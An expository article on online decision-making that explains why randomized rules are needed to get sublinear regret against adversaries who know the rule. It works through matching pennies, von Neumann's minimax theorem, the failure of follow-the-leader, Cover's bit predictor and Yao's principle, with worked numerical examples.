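# Why randomization is necessary against adaptive adversaries in online decision-making

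## Repeated decisions against an opponent who knows the rule

Online decision-making is the study of choices that a person or program makes one after another, each before learning its outcome. The word "online" comes from computer science, where it describes procedures that act on each piece of input before the next one arrives. A weather forecaster works online in this sense, as does a wireless device that picks a frequency channel for every packet of data and finds out only afterwards whether the channel was free. Statisticians, game theorists and computer scientists have all shown that, against some opponents, a decision-maker has to leave part of the choice to chance.

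In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) let the costs come from any mechanism, including one that adapts to the decision-maker's behavior. Classical statistics would instead treat them as the output of a stable random process whose properties can be estimated from past costs. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi trace their approach to work in the 1950s by David Blackwell, James Hannan and Herbert Robbins, who used randomization to obtain guarantees that are impossible without it.

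The adversary is whatever sets the costs. It may be a real opponent, such as a card player or someone jamming a radio channel, or a hypothetical one that represents the worst case. Either way, it knows the decision-maker's rule, which is the complete procedure for making the next choice based on the past. This assumption is strong, but it is useful because a guarantee that holds under it does not depend on keeping the method secret.

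### The game, round by round

The decision-maker has a fixed list of actions, say A and B, and plays for T rounds. Each round goes like this:

1. The decision-maker applies its rule to the record of past rounds and obtains a probability for each action. A rule without randomness puts probability 1 on a single action.
2. The adversary, who can work out the same probabilities, assigns every action a loss, a number from 0 (no cost) to 1.
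3. A random draw with the probabilities from step 1 selects the action.
4. Both sides see the action and all the losses, and the decision-maker suffers the loss of the action it played.

Steps 2 and 3 can also happen at the same moment, as *Online Convex Optimization and No-Regret Learning* (Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) describes. The adversary must commit to a round's losses before it sees that round's draw. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi represent the draw as a new random number between 0 and 1 each round, independent of everything earlier. This number is the only part of the game that the adversary cannot compute. If the rule gives A probability 0.3 and B probability 0.7, a number below 0.3 selects A and any other number selects B.

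Three rounds are enough to show the bookkeeping:

| Round | Action played | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

A total loss of 2.1 means little by itself, since an adversary could set every loss to 1 and no rule could do anything about it. The theory therefore works with regret, the decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action on the same losses. Here B would have cost 0.9 over the three rounds, so the regret is 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2. In symbols, if i_t is the action played in round t and ℓ_t(i) is the loss of action i in that round,

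R_T = Σ_t ℓ_t(i_t) − min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i).

Regret can be negative. A decision-maker who had played B, A, B would have lost 0.5, which is 0.4 less than B alone.

Over a long game, what matters is how fast regret grows. If it grows in proportion to the number of rounds T (linear regret), the average shortfall per round never goes away. If it grows only like the square root of T, the average shortfall shrinks toward zero. The literature calls this second case "no regret", a slightly misleading name because the total may still be large. A randomized rule's regret depends on its random draws, so many theorems concern the expected regret.

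In step 4, the decision-maker also learns the losses of the actions it did not play. In the harder "bandit" version (named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits"), it sees only the loss of the action it played. According to Belmega and colleagues, this raises the lowest achievable regret by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of actions, but regret can still grow more slowly than T.

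### Why the benchmark is a single action

The decision-maker is compared with B alone, even though the sequence B, A, B in the table costs only 0.5, because nobody can meet the stricter standard. Suppose that in each of 10,000 rounds a coin toss decides which of two actions costs 1, while the other costs 0. No one can foresee the toss, so every rule loses 5,000 on average. The best sequence in hindsight loses nothing, so every rule has an expected regret of 5,000 against it, and this measure can't distinguish good rules from bad ones. The single action that turns out better loses about 4,960 on average, so every rule has an expected regret of about 40 against it.

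Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a randomized rule can also compete with an intermediate benchmark, the best sequence that changes action only a few times. When the rule is tuned to the number of rounds T, their bound on its expected regret is √(T ln N / 2), where N is the number of sequences in the comparison. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and at most four changes, there are about 8 × 10¹⁴ sequences and the bound is about 415. Including all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences raises it to almost 5,900, which is worse than coin-flipping achieves. For the bound to be useful, ln N has to be small relative to T. The smallest natural comparison class is the set of sequences that repeat a single action.

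The benchmark is still demanding because the decision-maker learns which action was best only when the game is over, and the adversary can keep that undecided until the end. However, low regret only means doing nearly as well as the best action, so if both actions turn out to be terrible, a decision-maker with no regret has done terribly too.

### What the adversary sees

Under a deterministic rule, the past determines the next action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, from which the decision-maker draws the action to take. Game theorists call the actions themselves pure strategies.

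Adversaries differ in how much of the play they see. An oblivious adversary knows the rule but fixes all the losses before the game starts, without seeing any of the random draws. An adaptive adversary sets each round's losses after seeing all past actions, but not the current draw. Weather is the standard example of the first model, because a forecast does not change tomorrow's rain. The stock market fits the second, because traders react to what other traders have done.

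An adaptive adversary has no advantage over an oblivious one when the rule is deterministic. An adversary who knows the rule can simulate all 10,000 rounds in advance, work out which action the rule will choose in each, and set the losses accordingly, so it learns nothing more by watching the game. When the rule is randomized, an adaptive adversary learns how the earlier draws came out, which an oblivious one never does.

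Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider a large class of rules whose probabilities depend only on past losses and not on the decision-maker's own past draws. Knowing those draws does not help an adversary against such a rule. If the rule's expected regret is at most some number against every oblivious adversary, the same limit holds against every adaptive one, provided each round's loss is averaged over that round's draw. Past draws neither change the probabilities nor carry information about the next draw, so an adaptive adversary could have written down its worst losses beforehand. Bad luck in the draws can add to the total loss, but over 10,000 rounds it adds no more than about 152 with probability at least 99 percent. Regret in this form is measured on the losses that actually occurred and does not account for whether the adversary would have set other losses if the decision-maker had behaved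 differently.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest game in which hiding the draw makes a difference. The decision-maker hides a penny under its hand, heads or tails up, and the opponent guesses which. The decision-maker loses its penny to the opponent if the guess is right and wins one if it is wrong. On the scale from 0 to 1, a right guess is a loss of 1, a wrong guess is a loss of 0, and breaking even corresponds to 1/2.

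If the opponent knows which side of the penny is showing, it guesses that side and wins, so a pure choice that the opponent knows loses every time.

Now suppose the decision-maker shows heads with probability p, and the opponent knows p but not which side came up. Guessing heads inflicts an expected loss of p and guessing tails inflicts 1 − p, so the opponent chooses the guess with the larger expected loss. With p = 0.6, it guesses heads and inflicts 0.6. The two guesses are equally good only at p = 1/2, where the expected loss is 1/2 whatever the opponent guesses, even though it knows p.

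The equal probabilities come from this game's symmetry. If a match on heads still loses 1 but a match on tails loses only 0.5, always playing tails loses 0.5 to an opponent who knows the rule. Showing heads with probability 1/3 reduces the expected loss to 1/3, whichever side the opponent guesses: 1/3 × 1 for heads and 2/3 × 0.5 for tails.

### The minimax theorem

These calculations are instances of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928 in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Games of Strategy"). He had presented the work in Göttingen in December 1926 (Kjeldsen, 2001, *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*). The French mathematician Émile Borel had studied such games earlier in the decade but had not managed to prove the theorem.

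Von Neumann considered two players with opposed interests, each of whom chooses without knowing the other's choice. He asked what each could secure if, against the rules, the opponent did know. With pure choices, the two outcomes can differ. In matching pennies, the decision-maker loses 1 if the opponent knows its choice and 0 if it knows the opponent's. According to Kjeldsen, von Neumann got around this by letting each player choose probabilities instead of a number, and then draw the number from an urn filled in those proportions.

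Let ℓ(i, j) be the decision-maker's loss when it plays action i and the opponent plays j. Let p and q be their mixed strategies. The expected loss is

L(p, q) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j ℓ(i, j),

and the theorem, written in losses, is

min_p max_q L(p, q) = max_q min_p L(p, q) = V.

On the left, the decision-maker commits to its probabilities first, and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first and the decision-maker replies. Replying is never a disadvantage, so the left side can't be smaller than the right, even with pure choices. The theorem states that the two sides are equal when both players can use mixed strategies. A decision-maker with optimal probabilities therefore loses nothing, on average, by letting the opponent know them. The common number V is the value of the game, which is 1/2 in ordinary matching pennies and 1/3 in the version with unequal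 stakes.

The opponent may know the probabilities p_i, but randomizing protects the decision-maker only if the opponent can't see the drawn action before replying. An opponent who sees action i picks the reply j that maximizes the loss ℓ(i, j), so the expected loss is Σ_i p_i max_j ℓ(i, j). This is an average of the actions' worst-case losses, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The decision-maker could get that smallest loss without randomizing, by choosing the best single action even when the opponent knows it, so randomizing gains nothing.

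Kjeldsen notes that critics have called the minimax solution too defensive because it gives the best one can do in the worst case. This objection is strong in a repeated game. If an adversary assigns a loss of 1 to A and 0 to B in each of 10,000 rounds, a decision-maker who tosses a fair coin each time loses about 5,000, in line with the value of matching pennies. Always choosing B would have lost nothing, so the coin-tosser's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. To keep regret low, a rule has to shift its probabilities toward the actions that have done well while leaving the adversary unsure of the next draw.

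### The claim in exact form

Randomization is necessary to guarantee sublinear regret when the decision-maker must commit to one of at least two actions in each round and an adversary who knows the rule may set any losses between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, every deterministic rule has linear regret against some adversary. Some randomized rules, however, have expected regret that grows more slowly than T against every adversary, oblivious or adaptive, that sets each round's losses before seeing that round's draw.

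The need for randomization depends largely on the assumption that an adversary chooses the losses. Belmega and colleagues show that a deterministic rule is enough to make the average regret vanish when each action's losses instead come from a fixed probability distribution.

With two actions and 10,000 rounds, an adversary who knows a deterministic rule can make it lose every round, which leaves it with a regret of at least 5,000, or 0.5 per round. A rule whose regret grows like √T would have a regret on the order of √10,000 = 100, or about 0.01 per round.

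## 1951 to 1965: why every deterministic rule can be defeated

Perhaps the most natural deterministic rule is follow-the-leader, which in each round picks the action with the smallest total loss so far. It requires only one running total per action. It descends from a method that successfully computes solutions to games.

### Fictitious play

Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that optimal mixed strategies exist, but finding them in a large game takes a lot of computation. In 1951 George W. Brown proposed a shortcut called fictitious play, in which two imaginary players repeat the game many times. Each player looks at how often the opponent has used each action so far and picks the best single action against that mix. According to the lecture notes *Fictitious Play*, Brown conjectured that this would solve any two-player game in which one side's loss is the other's gain. In the same year Robinson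 (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved him right: the frequencies with which the players use their actions approach optimal mixed strategies. (Modern textbooks describe a slightly different procedure. Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that they have changed the order in which the players update their beliefs.)

Follow-the-leader is one player's part in this procedure. Suppose that in matching pennies the opponent has guessed heads 60 times and tails 40 times. The decision-maker would have lost 60 rounds by always showing heads and 40 by always showing tails, so tails is the leader. Tails is also the best reply to an opponent who guesses heads 60 percent of the time.

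Robinson's theorem, which made this way of playing look reasonable, describes only the frequencies of play when both players follow the procedure. If an opponent knows that the decision-maker follows the leader and shows heads whenever the total losses are equal, the opponent can predict every move. In the first round, the decision-maker shows heads and the opponent guesses heads. Tails now has the smaller total loss, so the decision-maker shows tails and the opponent guesses tails. The totals are then equal again, and the cycle repeats. After 10,000 rounds, the decision-maker has shown heads exactly half the time, which is the optimal frequency, and has lost every round.

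### The alternating sequence

The opponent in this example had to know how the rule breaks ties. *Efficient Algorithms for Online Decision Problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2004) gives a sequence of losses that works without that knowledge: (0, 1/2), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on. Each pair lists the loss of A, then the loss of B. The loss of 1/2 in round 1 ensures that the totals are never equal again.

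| Round | Total of A before | Total of B before | Action played | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

From round 2 onward, the leader starts each round half a point ahead and then loses 1 point. Over 10,000 rounds, follow-the-leader loses 9,999 points, or 9,999.5 if it starts with B. Always choosing A would have lost 5,000 points and always choosing B 4,999.5, so the regret is about 5,000. Tossing a fair coin in every round would have lost 4,999.75 points on average, a quarter of a point more than always choosing B.

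Follow-the-leader is also used in data compression. Adaptive Huffman coding encodes each symbol of a message as a string of bits, using shorter strings for the symbols that have been most frequent so far. Kalai and Vempala identify this as follow-the-leader applied to the choice of code, and mention alternating 0s and 1s as a natural concern there too.

A deterministic rule that checks for alternation would incur almost no loss on this sequence. The example therefore does not show whether some more sophisticated deterministic rule is safe on every sequence.

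### The proof for all deterministic rules

Every deterministic rule can be defeated, according to a theorem in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). For any deterministic rule that chooses among K actions, there is a sequence of losses on which the rule loses 1 in each of T rounds, while the best single action loses at most T/K in total.

The adversary builds this sequence one round at a time. Before round 1 there is no past, so a deterministic rule has only one possible first action. The adversary gives that action a loss of 1 and every other action a loss of 0. The record of round 1 then determines the rule's second action, and the adversary assigns the losses for round 2 in the same way. Repeating this for T rounds gives the rule a total loss of T.

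In every round the losses of the K actions add up to exactly 1, so over the whole game they add up to T. The average total per action is T/K, and the smallest total can't be larger than the average. The regret is therefore at least

T − T/K = T(1 − 1/K).

With 10,000 rounds this is 5,000 for two actions and 9,000 for ten.

In this construction, an action's total loss equals the number of times the rule played it, so the best action in hindsight is the one the rule played least. A rule that divides its rounds evenly among the actions has the minimum regret, T(1 − 1/K). A rule that always plays A has a regret of T, because B's total loss is zero.

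The proof requires only that the past determine the next action, so it also applies to more complicated rules, such as those that search the record for patterns. It applies even to a rule that takes its choices from the digits of π, which look random but are the same for everyone who computes them. It also holds in the bandit version of the game, where the only difference is that the rule has less information about the past.

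The adversary has to tailor the sequence to the rule, because for any given sequence some deterministic rule happens to make the best choice every time.

An oblivious adversary is enough for this, because it can simulate the rule and write down the whole sequence before the game begins.

The adversary does need to know the rule, but an opponent who starts without that knowledge may be able to learn some of it. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built machines at Bell Labs that played matching pennies against people. *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2016) mentions accounts that these machines consistently predicted untrained players' choices better than chance. Presumably few of those players were following a rule they could have written down, but people are bad at producing random sequences.

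### What randomized rules can achieve

By then, David Blackwell and James Hannan had already proved that randomized rules can avoid this failure. Blackwell's theory of approachability (1956) gives conditions under which a player in a repeated game can steer the average outcome into a target region, whatever the opponent does. Vanishing average regret is one such target. In 1957 Hannan showed that follow-the-leader has low regret if the player adds random noise to the totals before picking the leader.

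Thomas Cover's 1965 paper gave an exact answer for the simplest case, predicting a sequence of bits. In each round the predictor guesses heads or tails, then learns the true bit and loses 1 if it was wrong. It is compared with two constant predictors, one that always guesses heads and one that always guesses tails. A deterministic predictor fails here too, because the adversary can choose the opposite of each guess.

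Cover started from the fact that every predictor makes T/2 mistakes on average over all 2^T sequences of T bits, because averaging over them is the same as predicting fair coin tosses. A predictor that makes fewer than T/2 mistakes on some sequences must therefore make more than T/2 on others. Cover asked which ways of distributing the mistakes are possible.

An error profile φ gives the expected number of mistakes φ(y) for every sequence y. A profile is stable if changing a single bit of the sequence changes φ by at most 1. As Rakhlin and Sridharan restate the result, some randomized predictor achieves a given stable profile exactly if and only if the profile averages T/2 over all sequences. If the average is higher than T/2, some randomized predictor makes at most φ(y) expected mistakes on every sequence y.

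The coin-toss argument shows that the average can't be lower. For the other direction, Rakhlin and Li (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, work backward from the last round. In each round the predictor picks its probability of saying heads so that, counting the mistakes still allowed, it ends up equally well off whichever bit comes next. That probability is

p_t = 1/2 + 1/2 · E[φ(past, tails, future) − φ(past, heads, future)],

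where E averages over future bits drawn by fair coin tosses. The tosses are only a device for the calculation, and the real sequence can be anything. Stability keeps the difference between −1 and 1, so that p_t is a valid probability.

To obtain low regret, set φ(y) to the number of mistakes of the better constant predictor plus a constant C, and choose C so that the average comes out at T/2. Take three rounds. The better constant predictor makes no mistakes on HHH and TTT and one mistake on each of the other six sequences, an average of 0.75. Half of three is 1.5, so C = 0.75. The formula then gives these probabilities (with heads and tails exchanged if the first bit is tails):

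| Bits so far | Probability of saying heads |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| H | 3/4 |
| H, H | 1 |
| H, T | 1/2 |

On HHH the expected number of mistakes is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75. On HHT it is 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75, and on HTH it is 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.75. The expected regret is 0.75 on all eight sequences, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing among them. Against a deterministic predictor, the adversary could have forced a regret of at least 2. Cover's predictor stops randomizing after two heads, because by then heads is certain to be the better constant prediction.

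For longer games, C is half the expected gap between the number of heads and the number of tails in T fair tosses, and it grows like √T. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998), in *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, put it between 0.3535√T and 0.5√T for every T, and Cover had shown that C/√T approaches 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Over 10,000 rounds, C is about 40. Every rule has this much regret on average against fair coin tosses, so no predictor can guarantee less. If 3,000 of the 10,000 bits are heads, Cover's predictor makes about 3,040 mistakes on average, without knowing in advance that tails would dominate.

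Adding chance to a rule is not enough to keep its regret small. The SciVideos lecture slides *A Bit of Sequence Prediction* test a rule that predicts heads with probability equal to the share of heads so far. The test sequence is all tails for the first third and all heads after that. Over 10,000 rounds, always predicting heads makes about 3,330 mistakes. The frequency-matching rule makes about 3,660 on average, because it keeps predicting tails too often long after the switch. Its regret of about 330 grows in proportion to T, so over a million rounds it would be about 33,000, compared with 400 for Cover's predictor.

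### Where follow-the-leader works

Many people still use follow-the-leader, which is hard to beat on the right data. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) shows that its regret is never more than the number of times the lead changes from one action to another. In the alternating sequence, the lead changes in every round after the first. If each round's losses instead come independently from a fixed distribution, and one action has a strictly lower average loss than the others, the lead changes only finitely often and the regret stays bounded.

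Suppose A has a loss of 1 with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The chance that B is level or ahead after t rounds is at most e^(−0.02t), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their means. Adding up these chances and multiplying by 0.2, the average extra loss from each wrong choice, gives an expected regret of at most about 10, however long the game lasts. If A and B have the same average loss, the lead can keep changing, but the regret over T rounds still grows no faster than √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

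Rules designed for the worst case can do worse than follow-the-leader on such data. De Rooij and colleagues note that methods such as Hedge, which chooses actions at random while favoring those that have done well, typically still have regret of order √T where follow-the-leader's regret is bounded. Their algorithm, FlipFlop, alternates between follow-the-leader and a version of Hedge. Its regret stays within a constant factor of the smaller of follow-the-leader's regret and the worst-case guarantee for that version of Hedge.

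The weight this defense deserves depends on where the losses come from. In *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction*, Huang, Lattimore and colleagues (2017) find it hard to argue that an adversary generates data such as weather records, but equally hard to defend exact statistical assumptions about them.

The theorem about deterministic rules still holds for random data, but the bad sequences are very unlikely. For a deterministic bit predictor, each pattern of right and wrong answers corresponds to exactly one sequence of bits, so the predictor is wrong in every round on exactly one of the 2^T sequences of length T. Fair coin tosses produce that sequence with probability 2^(−T), but an adversary who knows the predictor can choose it.

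Follow-the-leader can also do well against a real adversary if the loss is curved, so that it rises faster the further a decision is from the ideal one. Suppose the decision-maker names a number between 0 and 1, the adversary then names another, and the loss is the squared distance between them. The leader is then the average of the adversary's past numbers, and round t can move this average by at most 1/t. Huang and colleagues recall a general inequality that limits follow-the-leader's regret to how much lower its loss would have been if it had switched to each new leader one round early. In this game, that difference is less than 18 over 10,000 rounds and grows only like the logarithm of T. An adversary who alternates between 0 and 1 gains little, because the leader settles near 1/2, which is also the best fixed number.

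Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for losses without curvature when the set of possible decisions has a curved boundary, such as a disk. Each round's loss is then a vector, and the leader is the point on the rim that lies opposite the average of the past vectors. A single new vector usually turns this direction only slightly. The regret is at most

2M²(1 + ln T) / (λL),

where M is the length of the longest possible loss vector, λ is the smallest curvature of the boundary and L is the shortest length that the running average ever has. For a disk of radius 1 with M = 1 and L = 1/2, the bound is about 41 after 10,000 rounds. The condition on L is essential. If the loss vectors alternate between left and right, after a first vector of half the length, the running average shrinks toward zero and the leader jumps from one side of the disk to the other in every round. The regret is then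 linear again.

Neither result contradicts the theorem, because its proof needs an adversary who can assign a loss of 1 to the chosen action and 0 to all the others. With squared distance as the loss, numbers close to a high-loss number have nearly as high a loss, and follow-the-leader changes its choice in small steps. But when the only choices are A and B, even a tiny change in the total losses can make follow-the-leader switch from one to the other.

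## 1977: Yao's principle and the hardest distribution of inputs

The argument that defeats every deterministic rule fails against a randomized one, because the adversary no longer knows which action to punish. A limit on randomized rules looks harder to prove, since there are endless ways of using chance. In 1977 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed, in *Probabilistic Computations: Toward a Unified Measure of Complexity*, that it is enough to study deterministic algorithms on randomly generated inputs. If none of them can get its average loss below some number, then no randomized algorithm can get below that number on its worst input.

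### Rules as rows, sequences as columns

A randomized rule usually draws a new random number in each round, but it could just as well draw them all before the game and store them. After that, it is deterministic. Kesselheim (2020), in *Yao's Principle*, therefore defines a randomized algorithm as a probability distribution over deterministic algorithms. Such an algorithm is a mixed strategy in a game where each pure strategy is a complete program.

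With two rounds of bit prediction, the whole game fits in a table. A deterministic predictor consists of three guesses: one for the first bit, one for the second bit if the first was heads, and one for the second bit if the first was tails. That gives eight predictors, which face four possible sequences. Each entry on the right is the regret, the predictor's mistakes minus those of the constant predictor that does better on that sequence.

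| First guess | Guess after H | Guess after T | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| H | H | T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H | T | H | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| H | T | T | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| T | H | H | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| T | H | T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T | T | H | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| T | T | T | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row contains a 1 or a 2, so an adversary who knows the row can inflict a regret of at least 1. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin before the game to choose between the second row and the sixth. The average of these two rows is 1/2 in every column, so the adversary can inflict an expected regret of only 1/2. This mixture is follow-the-leader with a coin toss to settle the tie in round 1. The choice of rows matters, because mixing the first row with the last gives 1, 0, 0, 1, which is no better than a deterministic rule.

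### The inequality

Write c(a, x) for the cost of deterministic algorithm a on input x. A randomized algorithm chooses a with probability p_a. Separately, pick any probability distribution over the inputs and let q_x be the probability of x. Yao's inequality is

max_x Σ_a p_a c(a, x) ≥ min_a Σ_x q_x c(a, x).

The left side is the randomized algorithm's expected cost on its worst input. The right side is the average cost of the deterministic algorithm that does best on the chosen distribution. Kesselheim's proof takes three steps:

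1. max_x Σ_a p_a c(a, x) ≥ Σ_x q_x Σ_a p_a c(a, x), because the largest of several numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them.
2. Σ_x q_x Σ_a p_a c(a, x) = Σ_a p_a Σ_x q_x c(a, x), because the order of summation doesn't matter.
3. Σ_a p_a Σ_x q_x c(a, x) ≥ min_a Σ_x q_x c(a, x), because a weighted average is at least as large as the smallest number in it.

Each row of the table adds up to 2, so every deterministic predictor has an average regret of 1/2 if all four sequences are equally likely. By Yao's inequality, no randomized predictor can guarantee less. The coin-toss mixture achieves 1/2, so it is optimal.

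The inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, but a badly chosen one gives a useless bound. If the sequence is always HH, the predictor that always guesses heads has no regret, and the inequality gives a lower bound of only 0 on the worst-case regret of a randomized predictor.

### The equality

The full principle states that some distribution gives a bound with no slack:

min_p max_x Σ_a p_a c(a, x) = max_q min_a Σ_x q_x c(a, x).

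Bun (2019), in *Distributional Complexity, Yao's Principle*, derives Yao's principle from von Neumann's minimax theorem. A designer chooses an algorithm (a row) and an adversary chooses an input (a column). By the minimax theorem, when both may use mixed strategies, the value of the game is the same whoever commits first. The player who moves second gains nothing by mixing. Once the designer has fixed the probabilities p, the expected cost of a mixture of inputs is an average over single inputs, so one of those inputs is at least as costly as the mixture. Likewise, a designer who already knows the adversary's probabilities q can reply with a single deterministic algorithm. Replacing the second player's mixture with a single choice on each side of von Neumann's equation gives Yao's principle.

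Bun also writes the two sides as linear programs, which optimize a linear objective under linear constraints. In terms of costs, the designer looks for probabilities p and the smallest number v such that Σ_a p_a c(a, x) ≤ v for every input x. The adversary looks for probabilities q and the largest number w such that Σ_x q_x c(a, x) ≥ w for every algorithm a. These programs are duals of each other, so their optimal values are equal by the strong duality theorem for linear programs.

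Many people call the inequality alone "Yao's principle". *Minimax Principle*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, objects to this because the inequality is the easy direction. The equality adds that the method is complete, meaning that some distribution of inputs always proves that no algorithm can beat what the best randomized algorithm achieves. Borodin and Pankratov (2019), in *Online Algorithms*, call the method by far the most popular way to prove limits on randomized algorithms.

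### A small matrix solved by hand

Kesselheim applies the principle to a standard problem about renting or buying skis. Suppose renting costs 1 per day and buying costs 2, and the skier will ski for either one day or a week but doesn't know which. The table shows the skier's cost divided by the cheapest possible cost for that length of trip. (Computer scientists call the worst such factor the competitive ratio.)

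| | One day | A week |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | 2 | 1 |
| Rent for a day, then buy | 1 | 1.5 |

Renting for longer before buying only makes the week more expensive, so these two rows are enough. Renting first is the better deterministic choice and guarantees a factor of 1.5.

If the skier buys at once with probability p, the expected factor is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p for one day and p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 0.5p for a week. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 1/3, which gives a factor of 4/3.

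If the trip lasts one day with probability q, buying at once gives 1 + q on average and renting first gives 1.5 − 0.5q. At q = 1/3, both are again 4/3. The skier can guarantee 4/3 but nothing lower, so both sets of probabilities are optimal.

Kesselheim solves the general case, where buying costs B, with a distribution under which every strategy has the same average cost: each day of skiing has a 1/B chance of being the last. Renting for one more day then costs 1 but has a 1/B chance of avoiding the purchase price B, so the average saving equals the cost. With B = 10, every strategy costs 10 on average, while someone who knew the length of the trip would pay about 6.5 on average. No randomized strategy can therefore guarantee a factor below 1.54. The best deterministic strategy, which rents for nine days and then buys, guarantees 1.9. As B grows, the randomized bound approaches e/(e − 1),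 or about 1.58, and the deterministic one approaches 2.

### Ten thousand coin flips

Cover's figure of about 40 for the unavoidable regret over 10,000 rounds is a case of Yao's inequality, with fair coin flips as the distribution of inputs. Every predictor's expected regret against T flips is half the average gap between the numbers of heads and tails.

An observation by Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014) in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* gives this average with almost no calculation. In a round where one constant predictor is ahead, it is wrong with probability 1/2, as is the predictor being tested, so the expected regret does not change. In a round that begins with a tie, one of the two constant predictors must be right, so the smaller of their mistake totals does not change, while the predictor being tested makes half a mistake on average. The expected regret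 is therefore half the expected number of rounds that begin with a tie.

The two totals are equal after 2m flips with probability of about 1/√(πm). Adding these probabilities over the game gives about √(2T/π) tied rounds, and half of that is

√(T/(2π)).

In 10,000 rounds, about 80 begin with a tie, so the expected regret is about 39.9.

This is an average over random sequences. By Yao's inequality, every randomized predictor has an expected regret of at least 39.9 on some sequence of 10,000 bits. An oblivious adversary can work out this sequence in advance, as it can for deterministic rules. The same lower bound applies when losses can be anything from 0 to 1, because the adversary can still give one action a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0 in every round.

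*Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella, 2022) gives a rule that nearly matches this limit. For losses between 0 and 1, its regret is at most √(T/(2π)) + 1.3. The smallest regret that anyone can guarantee over 10,000 rounds is therefore between 39.9 and 41.2. The rule takes a constant amount of computation per round, while Cover's original method needs preparatory computation that grows with the square of T.

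### What makes a distribution hard

Gravin and colleagues show that an optimal adversary can always give every action the same expected loss in each round, whatever has happened so far. All rules have the same expected regret against such an adversary. The adversary then only has to decide how to make the leading actions tie as often as possible. With two actions, it flips a fair coin each round to choose which one gets a loss.

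With three actions, the hardest distribution depends on the score so far. Gravin and colleagues solved this case for a game that ends after each round with a small fixed probability. Unless all three actions are tied, either the leader alone or both of the others suffer a loss, with equal probability. For four or more actions, they computed the hardest distribution numerically and found that it does not always have a simple description. Greenstreet and colleagues report rules whose regret over T rounds is about √(8T/(9π)) for three actions and √(πT/8) for four, or 53 and 63 in 10,000 rounds.

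Fair coin flips are also the hardest input distribution for many other benchmarks in bit prediction. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that, for any collection of benchmark predictors that fix all their forecasts before the game, the smallest regret anyone can guarantee equals the average regret under fair coin flips.

The hardest distribution can also show what the best rule is. With two actions, Gravin and colleagues find that the optimal rule picks each action with the probability that it would finish ahead if fair coins decided the remaining rounds. Suppose one action leads by 50 points with 5,000 rounds to go. The trailing action would finish ahead about 24 percent of the time, so the rule picks it with that probability. With only 100 rounds to go, the same lead would almost certainly hold, so the rule almost always picks the leader.

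### From many good replies to one good rule

The equality can be used to prove that good randomized rules exist. Suppose that for every distribution of inputs, some deterministic rule has an average cost of at most v. Then the right side of the equality is at most v, so the left side is too. This means that a single randomized rule has an expected cost of at most v on every input.

This gives a short proof that low regret is possible in bit prediction. Suppose first that the predictor knows the distribution from which the adversary draws the sequence. It can then compute the probability of heads in each round, given the past, and guess the more likely side. No constant predictor has a better chance of being right in any round, so a constant predictor can do better overall only if the bits happen to deviate from their probabilities in its favor. This deviation has a variance of at most 1/4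 in each round, and deviations in different rounds are uncorrelated, so their sum over T rounds has a standard deviation of at most √T/2. The expected regret is therefore also at most √T/2, which is 50 for 10,000 rounds.

This argument uses a different deterministic predictor for each distribution. But the equality implies that a single randomized predictor has an expected regret of at most 50 on every one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences, without any information about their source.

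The game theorist Sergiu Hart used the same reasoning in 1995 to show that calibrated forecasts exist. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which the forecast was 70 percent, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster who knows the strategy for producing rain can achieve this by announcing the true probability each day. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) calls it a big surprise that a single strategy is calibrated against every way of producing rain. To make the game finite, he restricts the forecasts to a grid and fixes the number of days. He proves that N³ days are enough to reduce the calibration error to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 0.1.

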